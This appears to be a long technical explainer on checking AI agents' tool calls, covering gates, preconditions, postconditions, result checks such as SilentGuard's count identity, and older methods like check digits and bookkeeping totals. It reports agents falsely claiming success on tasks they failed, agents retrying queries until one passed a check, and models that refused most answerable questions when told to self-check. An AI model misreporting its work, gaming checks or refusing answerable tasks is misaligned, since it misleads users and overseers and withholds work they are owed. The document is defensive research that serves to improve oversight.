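The wording of a rejection affects what the agent does next. In another test, Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models retried them.

| Information given to the model | Unsafe retries |
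|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would block these retries too, but each one takes time. "No approval for this amount; approved amount is empty" is therefore a better message than "payment rejected".

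### Preconditions for many tools

Writing a separate gate for every rule takes work. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract written as a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a command (here, the tool) and a postcondition. The harness keeps a typed record of facts it has verified. Before each step, it removes every tool whose precondition is false in that record, so the model can choose only from the rest. A tool's result enters the record only if it satisfies the postcondition.

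In tests on navigation, code repositories and financial analysis, ToolGate's preconditions rejected 17.6% of all tool calls: 8.4% contained invented values, 5.1% broke a format rule that an ordinary schema would enforce, and 4.1% needed a fact that no earlier step had established. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate fell from 57.0% with the full system to 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions, so checking results mattered more in these tests than checking calls in advance.

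*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) derives preconditions from the call itself. The program is for coding agents, which often assume that a file or software package exists when it doesn't. Of 4,398 recorded runs, 43.9% contained at least one such mistake. If an agent proposes to run the script "reproduce.py", StateMirror infers that the file must exist in the current folder and looks for it. If the script imports a function from a package, StateMirror checks that the package defines it. When StateMirror can't tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

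On 2,508 actions that human experts had labeled, StateMirror found 72.2% of the mistaken calls, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. The best reviewer model found 53.5%, and 69.4% of its warnings were correct. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 seconds for the reviewer models. About three-quarters of StateMirror's misses occurred because it didn't recognize what the call assumed or couldn't reconstruct the relevant file.

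In 79 tasks where StateMirror blocked a call, the agent needed 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), but it solved 48 tasks both with and without the program. The unchanged total is unsurprising, because most of these mistakes would have produced an error message anyway. StateMirror reports them earlier, which saves the time and tokens the agent would have used to recover, whereas the airline gates stopped changes that would have raised no error.

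### Testing the new state before committing it

Actions that each look fine alone can cause harm in combination. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000. One plans to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each finds that its own purchase fits the budget, but together they would spend $105,000.

Sterling lets agents propose changes, but only a single coordinating program can make them. For each proposal, the program calculates the resulting state and checks it against the invariants. If spending stays within $100,000, the program commits the change. Once it has accepted the $45,000 purchase, the second purchase would bring spending to $105,000, so the program rejects it. An invariant can also return a third verdict, "escalate", which sends the proposal to a person. Sterling proves that the program never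 commits a state that breaks an invariant, whatever the agents propose.

The programmer states the budget limit once, and it covers purchases, refunds and any tool added later. With a separate gate for each action, the programmer has to work out how every action could affect the budget.

A program can check an action's result in advance only if it can calculate that result before anything irreversible happens. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulator for experiments with agents, calculates the outcome of an action, checks it and discards it if an invariant fails. A real laboratory can't undo a reaction, and a company can't always get a payment back. For the invoice, the harness could calculate the new balance of the supplier's account and test it before contacting the bank, but the calculated balance will be correct only if the bank carries out exactly the payment the harness requested.

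### Rules that code cannot decide

All of these methods need a rule that code can evaluate from the arguments and the available state, such as "The manager has approved this amount." Code can evaluate "The goods were of acceptable quality" only if somebody has inspected the goods and recorded the result. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules that require legal interpretation or human judgment, and their gates cannot resolve ambiguous requests.

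A precondition can check a judgment if the judgment is recorded as part of the state. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books hotels for a family. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough, so the parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt that will rate each hotel from photos and reviews. The system records the rating, and code then enforces a minimum of 7 out of 10. If the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence, it gets the same rating, so it can't keep asking until the rating is high enough.

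In the same system, the agent must supply a formal proof that each call will satisfy the contract, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. This extends what a harness can enforce, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. For example, the agent can prove that each payment keeps total spending below 2,000 euros, whatever order of payments it chooses. The proof covers the hotel's recorded rating but not its actual quality.

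Relying on a model's judgment brings back the uncertainty that gates were meant to remove. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had a model decide whether a message called for an action, and a gate enforced its decisions. A smaller agent did worse with this gate than with the conversation alone. Models can also make mistakes on questions that code could settle. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 airline and retail calls, it disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77. The records showed that the model was factually wrong in 30 of these cases and the checker in 3. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy. In four cases, the model decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for a 24-hour cancellation rule. Reviewing calls with a model also increased the average running time by 74% in their airline tests.

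A person can make the missing judgment instead, as the manager does for the invoice. Ciliberto and colleagues object that approving every action by hand defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. Even occasional approvals can delay other work. In Sterling's design, all other activity stops while a person considers an escalated proposal, so that the decision applies to the current state. The person may also approve a change that breaks an invariant, in which case the proof no longer protects the system.

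## Postconditions: checking what a tool did or returned

A postcondition is a condition that the harness tests after a tool has run. The harness needs one to catch, for example, a payment that the tool reports as sent but never stores. If the tool changes something, the harness can usually check whether the change took place by looking at the records. Tools that only read, such as a search, are harder to check, because the harness has to find out whether the response answers the request, and a wrong number can look exactly like a right one.

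### Agents that claim success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a false success when the agent says it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. Advani collected 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the tests of gates. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and its labels matched human labels for 91.5% of a set of 200 failures.

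The agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%). In 753 it did not, for example saying it could not help or passing the customer to a person, and 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model which tended to infer that the action must have worked instead of checking.

False success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state. This fits the idea that an independent check of the state prevents false success. But telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, and other differences between the domains may explain more of the gap.

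Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for shopping, music and other personal tasks. Some of these agents record in a database whether they succeeded. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded a success. Many of these agents had read a lot of data and then declared the task finished without changing anything.

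Asking another model whether the agent had succeeded worked badly. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts, and gave some of them the full task specification. The best result on τ²-bench was an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on the wording of other runs did better. If people can review 10% of all runs, the classifier's picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's picks. However, half of the runs the classifier picked were fine, and it needs labeled examples from the domain where it will be used.

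The judges and the classifier both work from a record of the run. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the environment, but did not test this. This check would probably miss some of the 616 cases. The sorting program looked only at the last message, so it would also have counted an agent that canceled a flight against the airline's policy and truthfully reported it. The claim would match the database, so only a gate, or a rule about which final states are allowed, would catch the violation.

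### Reading the state back

To check a payment, the harness queries the payment database for all payments on the invoice instead of relying on the success code. The postcondition requires exactly one payment, with the right supplier, amount and date. Checking only that a payment exists would miss duplicate payments and half-written records.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) give a postcondition check three verdicts: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because many services keep copies of their data on several servers, and a read just after a write may reach a server that has not yet received the change. A harness that treated the missing record as proof of failure might pay a supplier twice. Their program waits and checks again when the verdict is unknown, and repeats the action only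 when the verdict is false. The repeated request carries the same identifying key as the original, so a service that supports such keys can discard the duplicate.

The test of the program used a simulator, one small model and 25 runs per setting. On one task, recording an invoice, agents without the program duplicated an action in 76% of runs at the highest fault rate, compared with 20% for agents that used it. This comparison probably overstates the program's benefit, because the prompt for the unprotected agents told them to retry without checking. The final invoice record was correct in at least 96% of runs with or without the program, so checking only that record would have missed most of the duplicates.

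The program reads the state only after an unclear reply, such as a timeout. When a tool reports success, the program accepts it, so it would miss the unstored payment in the invoice example. To catch silent errors, a harness also has to read the state after a success code. It should read the state again when the agent says the job is done, because if the agent never called the payment tool, the harness has had no call to check.

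The result of the check also depends on what the harness compares the record with. Suppose a manager approved a payment of 1,440.00, but the agent asked for 1,404.00 and the tool stored 1,404.00. The record matches the call but not the approval, so the harness should compare the payment with the approval.

### When the response shows no sign of the fault

Reading a record back can verify a write because the harness already has the values the record should contain. When an agent queries a catalog for the number of samples that meet two conditions, nobody knows the answer in advance. If the service returns 150 when the true count is 120, a check that the result is a positive whole number of plausible size will still pass.

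Dip and colleagues, who found the misnamed filter, measured how often models give wrong answers when a tool fails silently. They built a catalog of 400 records that returns only counts, and had seven models with downloadable weights answer 36 questions about it. They planted six kinds of fault in the catalog, such as ignoring a filter or joining two conditions with "or" instead of "and". The catalog always returned a success code, and repeating a request gave the same count, so neither revealed the fault. With no protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault.

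The researchers then gave a judge model the question, the request and the response, and had the harness block every result the judge flagged as suspect. Wrong answers fell only to 70.8%. When they also gave the judge counts from a few extra queries to the same catalog, evidence that the response did not contain, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

### Result checking and metamorphic relations

The idea of using a program to help check its own answers is much older than language models. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed it as a theory of program checking. A checker is a second program that tests one particular output and may run the original program on other inputs to do so. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines it by two requirements:

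- If the program is correct on every input, the checker always accepts its output.
- If the program is wrong on the input in question, the checker rejects the output with very high probability.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than working it out again. To check a claimed product *C* of two large matrices *A* and *B*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes on the order of *n*² steps, whereas *Fingerprints, Polynomials, and Pattern Matching* (Sinclair, 2003) says that multiplying them takes about *n*^2.81 in practice. A checker also has to test everything that makes an answer right. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* points out that a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. A program that always returned an empty list would pass a test of order alone.

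*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to test programs whose answers are hard to confirm. The tester runs the program again on a related input and checks whether the two outputs satisfy a known relationship, called a metamorphic relation. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from *c* to *a* on a map of two-way roads is 34 kilometers long. Confirming this on a large map would mean searching for shorter routes, but the shortest route from *a* to *c* must have the same length. If the program reports a different length, at least one of its answers is wrong, though matching answers could both still be wrong. Chen and colleagues add that tests on a live system must not change its data. An agent's harness can therefore repeat a search with different filters, but it can't test a payment tool by making more payments.

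Comparing the results of related queries is a good way to expose silent errors in databases. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) replaced part of a query's condition with the constant it should evaluate to, which should not change the query's result. They found 45 previously unknown bugs in five mature database systems, including SQLite and MySQL. Of these, 24 were logic bugs, which can silently produce wrong results.

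### The count identity

SilentGuard, a program by Dip and colleagues, applies a metamorphic relation to an agent's tool calls while the agent is working. Its main rule is that a condition splits the records a query finds into those that meet it and those that don't, so the counts of the two groups must add up to the query's count before anyone added the condition.

Suppose a catalog of 400 samples contains 150 tumor samples, of which 120 passed quality control and 30 did not. Of the other 250 samples, 200 passed. The agent asks for tumor samples that passed. The harness then sends two more queries, one for tumor samples that did not pass and one for all tumor samples. The counts from the first two queries must add up to the count from the third.

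| What the service does | Tumor, passed | Tumor, not passed | All tumor | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 120 | 30 | 150 | Holds |
| Ignores the quality filter | 150 | 150 | 150 | Broken |
| Joins the conditions with "or" | 350 | 200 | 150 | Broken |
| Drops the word "not" | 120 | 120 | 150 | Broken |
| Counts 15 "passed with warnings" as passed | 135 | 15 | 150 | Holds |

The last two rows show the check's weak points. A service that drops the word "not" gives the right count for the original request, but the check fails because the service gets the extra query wrong. A service that counts too many samples as passed gives a wrong count, but the check succeeds because the service makes the same mistake in every query.

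Testing only one condition can miss a fault. If the service ignores the tumor filter instead, the three counts are 320, 80 and 400, and the identity holds even though the answer should have been 120. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition. In a test of the harness without a model, this caught 97.2% of the faulty results across the six kinds of fault. The harness can also stop at the first failure, which catches just as many faulty results and reduces the average number of extra queries on each from 5.2 to 2.3.

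The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. In many databases, a sample with no quality entry counts as neither "passed" nor "not passed". If five tumor samples had no entry, a correct service could return 120, 25 and 150, and the check would raise a false alarm. Database testers handle this case with ternary logic partitioning, which adds a third query for records where the condition is neither true nor false. *SQLaser* (2024) lists it among the standard methods for finding logic bugs, but SilentGuard does not use it. The identity can also fail when someone adds a record between two queries, although it held for all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues tried on live public services.

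When a tool returns a list, SilentGuard checks that every record meets the filter, that no record appears twice and that the list's length matches the reported total. The filter check would catch the error in the invoice example, where the search tool returned another supplier's order, because the order's supplier number would not match the one requested. It could not show that the tool had left out an order.

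### Exact and learned checks

An exact check, such as the count identity, cannot fail on a correct result as long as its assumptions hold. The count identity assumes that the service handles "and" and "not" correctly, that no values are missing, and that the data stays the same during the test. Many tools allow no such check. For example, when a weather service returns a temperature, there is no second query whose result has to add up with it.

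For these tools, a program can infer rules from past results. If the price was positive in every earlier response, the program adopts the rule that prices are positive. It can also learn that a field always holds a whole number, that a currency is always one of four codes, or that one field is always a fixed multiple of another. These learned checks can reject a correct result because none of the past examples were like it.

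When a check fails, SilentGuard first repeats the call once, in case the fault was temporary. If an exact check fails again, the harness removes the value from the response before the model sees it. If only a learned check fails, the harness leaves the value in place and adds a warning. To decide how far to trust a learned check, Dip and colleagues estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past results on which it held. They would treat a learned check like an exact one if the estimate were 1% or less, which requires at least 98 past results. No learned check in their experiments had more than 52, so none led the harness to remove a value.

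### Withholding a value or warning about it

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on the count identity, using the same seven models and the same six faults.

| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Added a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Added a warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
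| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

A warning alone barely reduced wrong answers, although the models had not simply overlooked it. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Much of the problem was that the models seemed to treat a number as required. When the prompt also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell to 18.2%. With the same permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, since the models had no reason to doubt any particular count.

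With the warning and permission to abstain, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another, whereas with SilentGuard no model exceeded 3.7%. SilentGuard also gives the model permission to abstain, so its advantage comes mostly from hiding the failed count and rejecting any final count that did not come from a query that passed the check. In a variant where the failed count stayed visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, partly because agents kept trying other queries until one passed.

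SilentGuard avoids wrong answers by leaving questions unanswered, which also reduced correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%. Much of this loss probably comes from the fault in which the service drops the word "not", where the check fails even though the original count is often right. When there was no fault, the models' accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, the models would answer 67% of questions with SilentGuard, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of questions, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

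Under these faults, SilentGuard reduces correct answers by 14.0 percentage points and wrong answers by 72.3 points. This is a net benefit if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

Three more capable models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, also accepted the wrong counts. Without protection, they gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs on average, and Sol's rate of 89.4% was higher than that of any of the seven other models. SilentGuard reduced the average to 0.5%. Warnings cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Terra's was still 53.9% and Luna's 63.2%. The researchers also told the three models to run the count check themselves. This reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer most questions. With SilentGuard, accuracy on those tasks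 was 98.1%. All three models are older than GPT-6, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### A cheaper check on real services

In tests on nine real public services, the seven open models received documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, which led to wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, but the reduction did not come from the count identity. One of SilentGuard's simplest parts, the parameter check, did just as well alone. It compares each parameter name in a request with the service's published list and rejects any name that is not on it.

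| Protection | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Typed calls with a strict schema | 28.6% | 66.3% |
| Parameter check alone | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% |

Here the agents recovered instead of abstaining. The rejection usually listed the allowed names, so they could send a corrected request. The strict schema gave a similar benefit but left somewhat more wrong answers, and adding SilentGuard to it made almost no difference. Most of the remaining errors involved services such as UniProt, a protein database, where the filter is part of a longer search text whose contents a list of parameter names does not cover.

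The parameter check also can't catch a wrong value under a correct parameter name. In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings that ignores dates it can't parse. With the parameter check alone, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also repeats a request with a different filter value and treats an unchanged result count as a sign that the service ignored the filter. This second check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, because the agents had no way to find the right format and mostly abstained.

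### New faults and automatic repair

The figure of 1.7% applies to faults that Dip and colleagues had in mind when they designed the check. After finalizing the design, they wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the 36 questions through the harness without a model. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong results from 61.1% to 24.5% of the 216, but it also reduced the share of correct results from 38.9% to 19.0%. Every wrong result that got through came from a fault that left the identity intact, such as a search that also matched other words with the same stem.

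The researchers also tried having the harness repair a failed count by recomputing it with another method and returning the result if that method passed its own check. On the original six faults, this looked like the best option, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified.

In one of the new faults, part of the database failed to respond. Without any check, 20 of the 36 counts were wrong. Repair raised that to 34, while SilentGuard withheld all 36. Repair did better on a fault that skipped some records with equal values, recovering all 36 correct counts while SilentGuard again withheld everything. On the original faults, SilentGuard was the better choice only if a user considered a wrong answer more than about 44 times as bad as a correct one is good. On the new faults, that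 threshold fell to 0.8. Repair therefore makes sense only for faults that the programmer knows and can confirm, and programmers worried about silent errors rarely have a complete list of them.

### Advice that names another tool

Withholding a value does not help an agent finish its task. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) instead leaves every decision to the agent. Its program learns checks from fault-free runs of other tasks. When a result fails a check, the program leaves the result unchanged and attaches a note that gives the broken rule and lists tools that could do the same step. In one case, a weather tool returned text in a temperature field that had always held a whole number. The program noted this and listed the same tool, for a retry, and a second weather service.

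The notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on 80 difficult workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools return corrupted data without an error. They turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. A fifth model, tested separately, improved from 5 completed workflows to 20. In the step after a note, agents used one of the listed substitutes in 48.6% of cases and repeated the same call in 14.0%.

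Most of the benefit appears to come from the list of tools. In a follow-up experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran two models on 57 workflows each, for 114 runs per condition. The models completed 29 runs with no warning, 30 with a general warning attached to every tool result, and 43 with both the warning and the list. Naming the exact rule that a result had broken worked no better than a general warning, although the experiments were too small to detect a difference of less than about 18 points.

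It is unclear how much the detection itself contributes. In another experiment, the models completed 46 of 114 runs when every result came with a warning and the list, and 33 when only the suspect results did. Part of the gap may be because the learned checks missed the fault in some workflows. The checks did clearly reduce the number of warnings, from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91. This has some value because unnecessary warnings can do harm. On 114 fault-free runs, false alarms were followed by five new successes and five new failures.

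Learned checks can find only the kinds of error that their rules describe. To test this limit, someone who had not seen the rules wrote eight new faults based on published reports of real incidents. The checks detected about 46% of them. The rate was 83% on one model's runs for errors in structured values, such as a status code or a number, but 22% for errors inside plausible text. The checks never caught a result that the fault had truncated. The notes did not increase the number of completed tasks here, partly because the agents already completed about two-thirds of the tasks despite the fault.

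### Which faults suit which design

The two programs check for different evidence. The learned checks of Outcome Monitors canLook for values that break a pattern, such as a price of −5, but a count of 150 in place of 120 doesn't break one. When Dip and colleagues ran these checks on their catalog, 72.2% of answers remained wrong. The checks failed on 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the fault-free ones, so a failed check was not useful evidence of a wrong count. Blocking every result that failed a check still left 70.9% of answers wrong.

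ToolMaze's tools for booking, paying and sending messages, by contrast, offer no identity to test, so SilentGuard can use only learned checks and only warns. In tests by Dip and colleagues, agents with SilentGuard completed 36.0% of workflows with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for Outcome Monitors. They attribute the lead to repeating a failed call once, which gets past a temporary fault. On fault-free workflows, SilentGuard agents completed 52.5%, compared with 57.1% for Outcome Monitors. Completion was slightly lower when the harness withheld values because of learned checks than when it only warned, at 32.1% compared with 33.5%.

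The two research groups also measured different things. In the catalog experiment, the answer is a single number that no other tool can supply, so abstaining is the best an agent can do. In ToolMaze, another tool can often supply the missing data, and an agent that abstains fails the task. But an agent can complete a task and still pass on corrupted data. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test with faults from real incidents, a corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer in about a fifth of the unprotected runs where they could trace it. Nearly two-thirds of the runs in which this happened still counted as completed.

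The invoice agent could use both designs. If the order search returns an order from the wrong supplier, an exact check has failed, and the harness should withhold the order. If an exchange-rate service returns a rate far outside its usual range, the rate may still be correct, and the agent can check it against a second service. A note naming the second service is then more useful than an empty field, as long as the payment waits until the agent has compared the two rates.

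## Double-entry bookkeeping, check digits and control totals

Checking an exchange rate against a second service uses an old method. Bookkeepers, banks and publishers record the same fact in two forms and test whether they agree. The second form adds no information when both are correct, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

### The rule behind linear checks

Many of these checks are linear, which means that a program multiplies each number in a record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and expects zero. If the record is x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) and the weights are c = (c₁, ..., cₙ), the check is

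c·x = c₁x₁ + ... + cₙxₙ = 0

Suppose the correct record x passes, and an error e changes it to x + e. Then

c·(x + e) = c·x + c·e = c·e

The wrong record therefore passes exactly when c·e = 0. This condition does not depend on the correct values, so a programmer can work out which errors a check misses without knowing any of the records.

The count identity in SilentGuard is a check of this kind. Its weights are 1 for the number of samples that passed, 1 for the number that did not, and −1 for the total. If a service wrongly counts 15 samples as passed, the errors in these counts are (15, −15, 0). Their weighted sum is zero, so the check misses them.

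The rule also implies that a linear check, which random slips rarely pass, is easy to defeat on purpose. If every weight is nonzero, someone can put any wrong values in the first n − 1 fields and adjust the last field to make the check pass.

Some checks use only the remainder after division by a number m. They miss an error of size e in a value with weight c when c·e is a multiple of m, which is true of roughly one in m random errors.

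### Posting the invoice twice

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, as debits and credits that add up to the same amount. Debits increase expenses and assets, and credits increase what the company owes. For the invoice of 1,440.00, a bookkeeper makes these entries:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Goods purchased | 1,200.00 | |
| Tax to reclaim | 240.00 | |
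| Owed to the supplier | | 1,440.00 |
| Total | 1,440.00 | 1,440.00 |

When the company pays, the bookkeeper debits 1,440.00 to the supplier's account, which cancels the debt, and credits the same amount to the bank account. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper takes a trial balance by listing the balance of every account and totalling the debit and credit columns. This is a linear check in which debits have weight 1 and credits have weight −1.

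Suppose the bookkeeper posts the debits correctly but credits the supplier with 1,404.00 instead of 1,440.00. The columns now differ by 36.00, which is divisible by 9, and this suggests that two neighboring digits were swapped. Digits *a* and *b* are worth 10*a* + *b* before a swap and 10*b* + *a* after it, so the difference is 9(*a* − *b*), here 9 × (4 − 0) = 36. Swapping digits further to the left adds zeros to the difference, but it is still divisible by 9.

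If the difference is divisible by 9, somebody may have swapped two digits or misplaced a decimal point (1,440 − 144 = 9 × 144). It could also be a coincidence, since one whole number in nine is divisible by 9. Another common mistake, entering the 1,440.00 as a debit instead of a credit, makes the columns differ by twice that amount.

### Errors that leave the books balanced

A trial balance can agree even when the books are wrong. Textbooks list six kinds of error that it can't reveal.

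| Error | Example with the invoice |
|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody posts the invoice |
| Wrong account | The credit goes to another supplier |
| Wrong principle | The debit for printer paper goes to equipment, an asset, instead of an expense |
| Wrong original amount | The bookkeeper misreads the total as 1,404.00 and posts 1,170.00 plus 234.00 in tax |
| Reversed entry | The debits and credits change places |
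| Compensating errors | The credit is 36.00 too low, and so is an unrelated debit |

In every row, the error changes debits and credits by the same amount or moves an amount within one column, so c·e = 0. The misread total is the clearest example, because the two debits together are 36.00 too low and so is the credit.

Bookkeepers find such errors through reconciliation, which means comparing the books with a record that somebody else keeps. If the agent posts a payment that the payment tool never stored, the trial balance still agrees, but the bank statement has no matching line. A line can also be missing because the bank has not processed the payment yet.

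### A Luhn check digit, step by step

A check digit protects a single number, such as an account number, by adding a digit that depends on all the others. All mainstream credit card numbers use a formula that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM patented in 1960, according to Scientific American.

To calculate the Luhn check digit for supplier number 29047, a program doubles every second digit from the right, starting with the 7, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9.

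| Digit | 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contribution | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The contributions add up to 22. A check digit of 8 brings the sum to 30, the next multiple of 10, so the full number is 290478.

Any single wrong digit changes the sum, because each of the ten digits adds a different amount in either kind of position. Most swaps of adjacent digits change it too. If someone types 290748 instead of 290478, the sum is 36 and the number fails the check. But if someone swaps the 9 and the 0 and types 209478, the sum is still 30 and the check misses the error.

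A swap of neighboring digits goes unnoticed when doubling would change both digits by the same amount, ignoring multiples of 10. For the digits 0 to 9, the changes are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 0. Only 0 and 9 have the same change, so the formula misses only swaps between a 0 and a 9.

Replacing the doubling with another rearrangement of the digits would still leave some swaps undetected. To catch every swap, the rearrangement would have to change each of the ten digits by a different amount. With tens ignored, those amounts would be the numbers 0 to 9, which add up to 45. But a rearrangement contains the same ten digits as before, so the changes must add up to a multiple of 10. Since 45 is not a multiple of 10, at least two digits must change by the same amount.

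*Error Detecting Decimal Codes* (Verhoeff, 1969) constructs codes in which one decimal check digit catches every single-digit error and every swap of neighboring digits, which some mathematicians had concluded was impossible. Some of these codes replace addition with a way of combining the rotations and reflections of a pentagon, in which the order of the steps matters.

### ISBN-10 and IBAN

The ten-digit book number, ISBN-10, avoids the gap by using 11 instead of 10. A program multiplies the digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the sum must be a multiple of 11. The 1975 printing of Verhoeff's book has the number 90 6196 042 8, which gives

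90 + 0 + 48 + 7 + 54 + 30 + 0 + 12 + 4 + 8 = 253 = 23 × 11

A wrong digit changes the sum by its weight times the size of the mistake. Both are between 1 and 10, and because 11 is prime, their product is never a multiple of 11. Swapping any two different digits changes the sum by the difference between their weights times the difference between the digits, which is never a multiple of 11 for the same reason. For example, swapping the 9 and the 0 at the start of Verhoeff's number lowers the sum to 244, which is not a multiple of 11.

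The price is an awkward eleventh symbol. The check digit sometimes has to be 10, which ISBN-10 writes as X.

An international bank account number (IBAN) has two check digits. To verify them, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a two-digit number and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, so an error passes only if it leaves the remainder unchanged. For the number 29047, without a country code, this method gives the check digits 63, because 2,904,763 leaves a remainder of 1. Swapping the 9 and the 0 changes the remainder to 48, so the check catches the error.

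| | Luhn | ISBN-10 | IBAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | Always caught | Always caught | Always caught |
| Swapped neighbors | Caught, except 0 and 9 | Always caught | Always caught |
| Swapped digits two places apart | Never caught | Always caught | Always caught |
| Random numbers that pass | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 97 |

### How people mistype numbers

How much these differences matter depends on which mistakes people make. Verhoeff analyzed 12,112 pairs of six-digit numbers from Dutch payment services, each consisting of a correct number and what someone had entered instead. In 9,574 pairs (79%), only one digit was wrong, most often the last. In another 1,237 (10%), two adjacent digits were swapped, and in 99, the swapped digits were two places apart.

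Some of the rarer errors came from the sound of the numbers. In 59 pairs, people had confused numbers such as 60 and 16, which sound alike in Dutch, as they do in English. They confused 80 and 18 less often, probably because the Dutch words "tachtig" and "achttien" begin differently.

Verhoeff then counted how many of the 12,112 errors each check would have missed:

| Check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
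| Plain sum of the digits, modulo 10 | 1,470 |
| Weighted sum modulo 11, with 0 also standing for 10 | 321 |
| Luhn | 219 |
| Verhoeff's best pentagon code | 106 |
| Weighted sum modulo 11, as in ISBN-10 | 97 |

The second row shows a system whose designers wanted the strength of the modulo 11 check without its eleventh symbol, so they gave 0 two meanings. This more than tripled the number of missed errors and let 175 single wrong digits through. The comparison leaves out forgotten and added digits, which a rule about the number's length would catch.

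Verhoeff also described "immune" errors, which no check digit can catch. For example, someone who copies the wrong number correctly will copy its check digit correctly too. He did not know how common such errors were, but he saw that they limit the value of stronger codes. If a system has 100 errors a day and 50 are immune, one check digit might reduce the undetected errors to 55, but a second could reduce them only to about 50.5.

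Check digits can prevent a valid number of one type from being accepted as another. Verhoeff suggested that two systems could use different remainders, so that every valid number in one is invalid in the other. If a company did this with supplier numbers and order numbers, the validator would reject an order number in the supplier field even without a prefix such as "PO-", but it would still accept another supplier's number.

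### Control totals for a batch

When someone sends a whole batch of records, they can send a few totals with it, which the recipient calculates again. Suppose a company sends its bank three payments:

| Supplier number | Amount |
|---|---|
| 29047 | 1,440.00 |
| 20317 | 310.00 |
| 33108 | 2,250.00 |

The record count is 3 and the amount total is 4,000.00. The sum of the supplier numbers, 82,472, is a hash total, a sum useful only as a check. Each total catches different errors.

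| Error | Record count | Amount total | Hash total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment goes missing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 310.00 becomes 130.00 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 20317 becomes 20371 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
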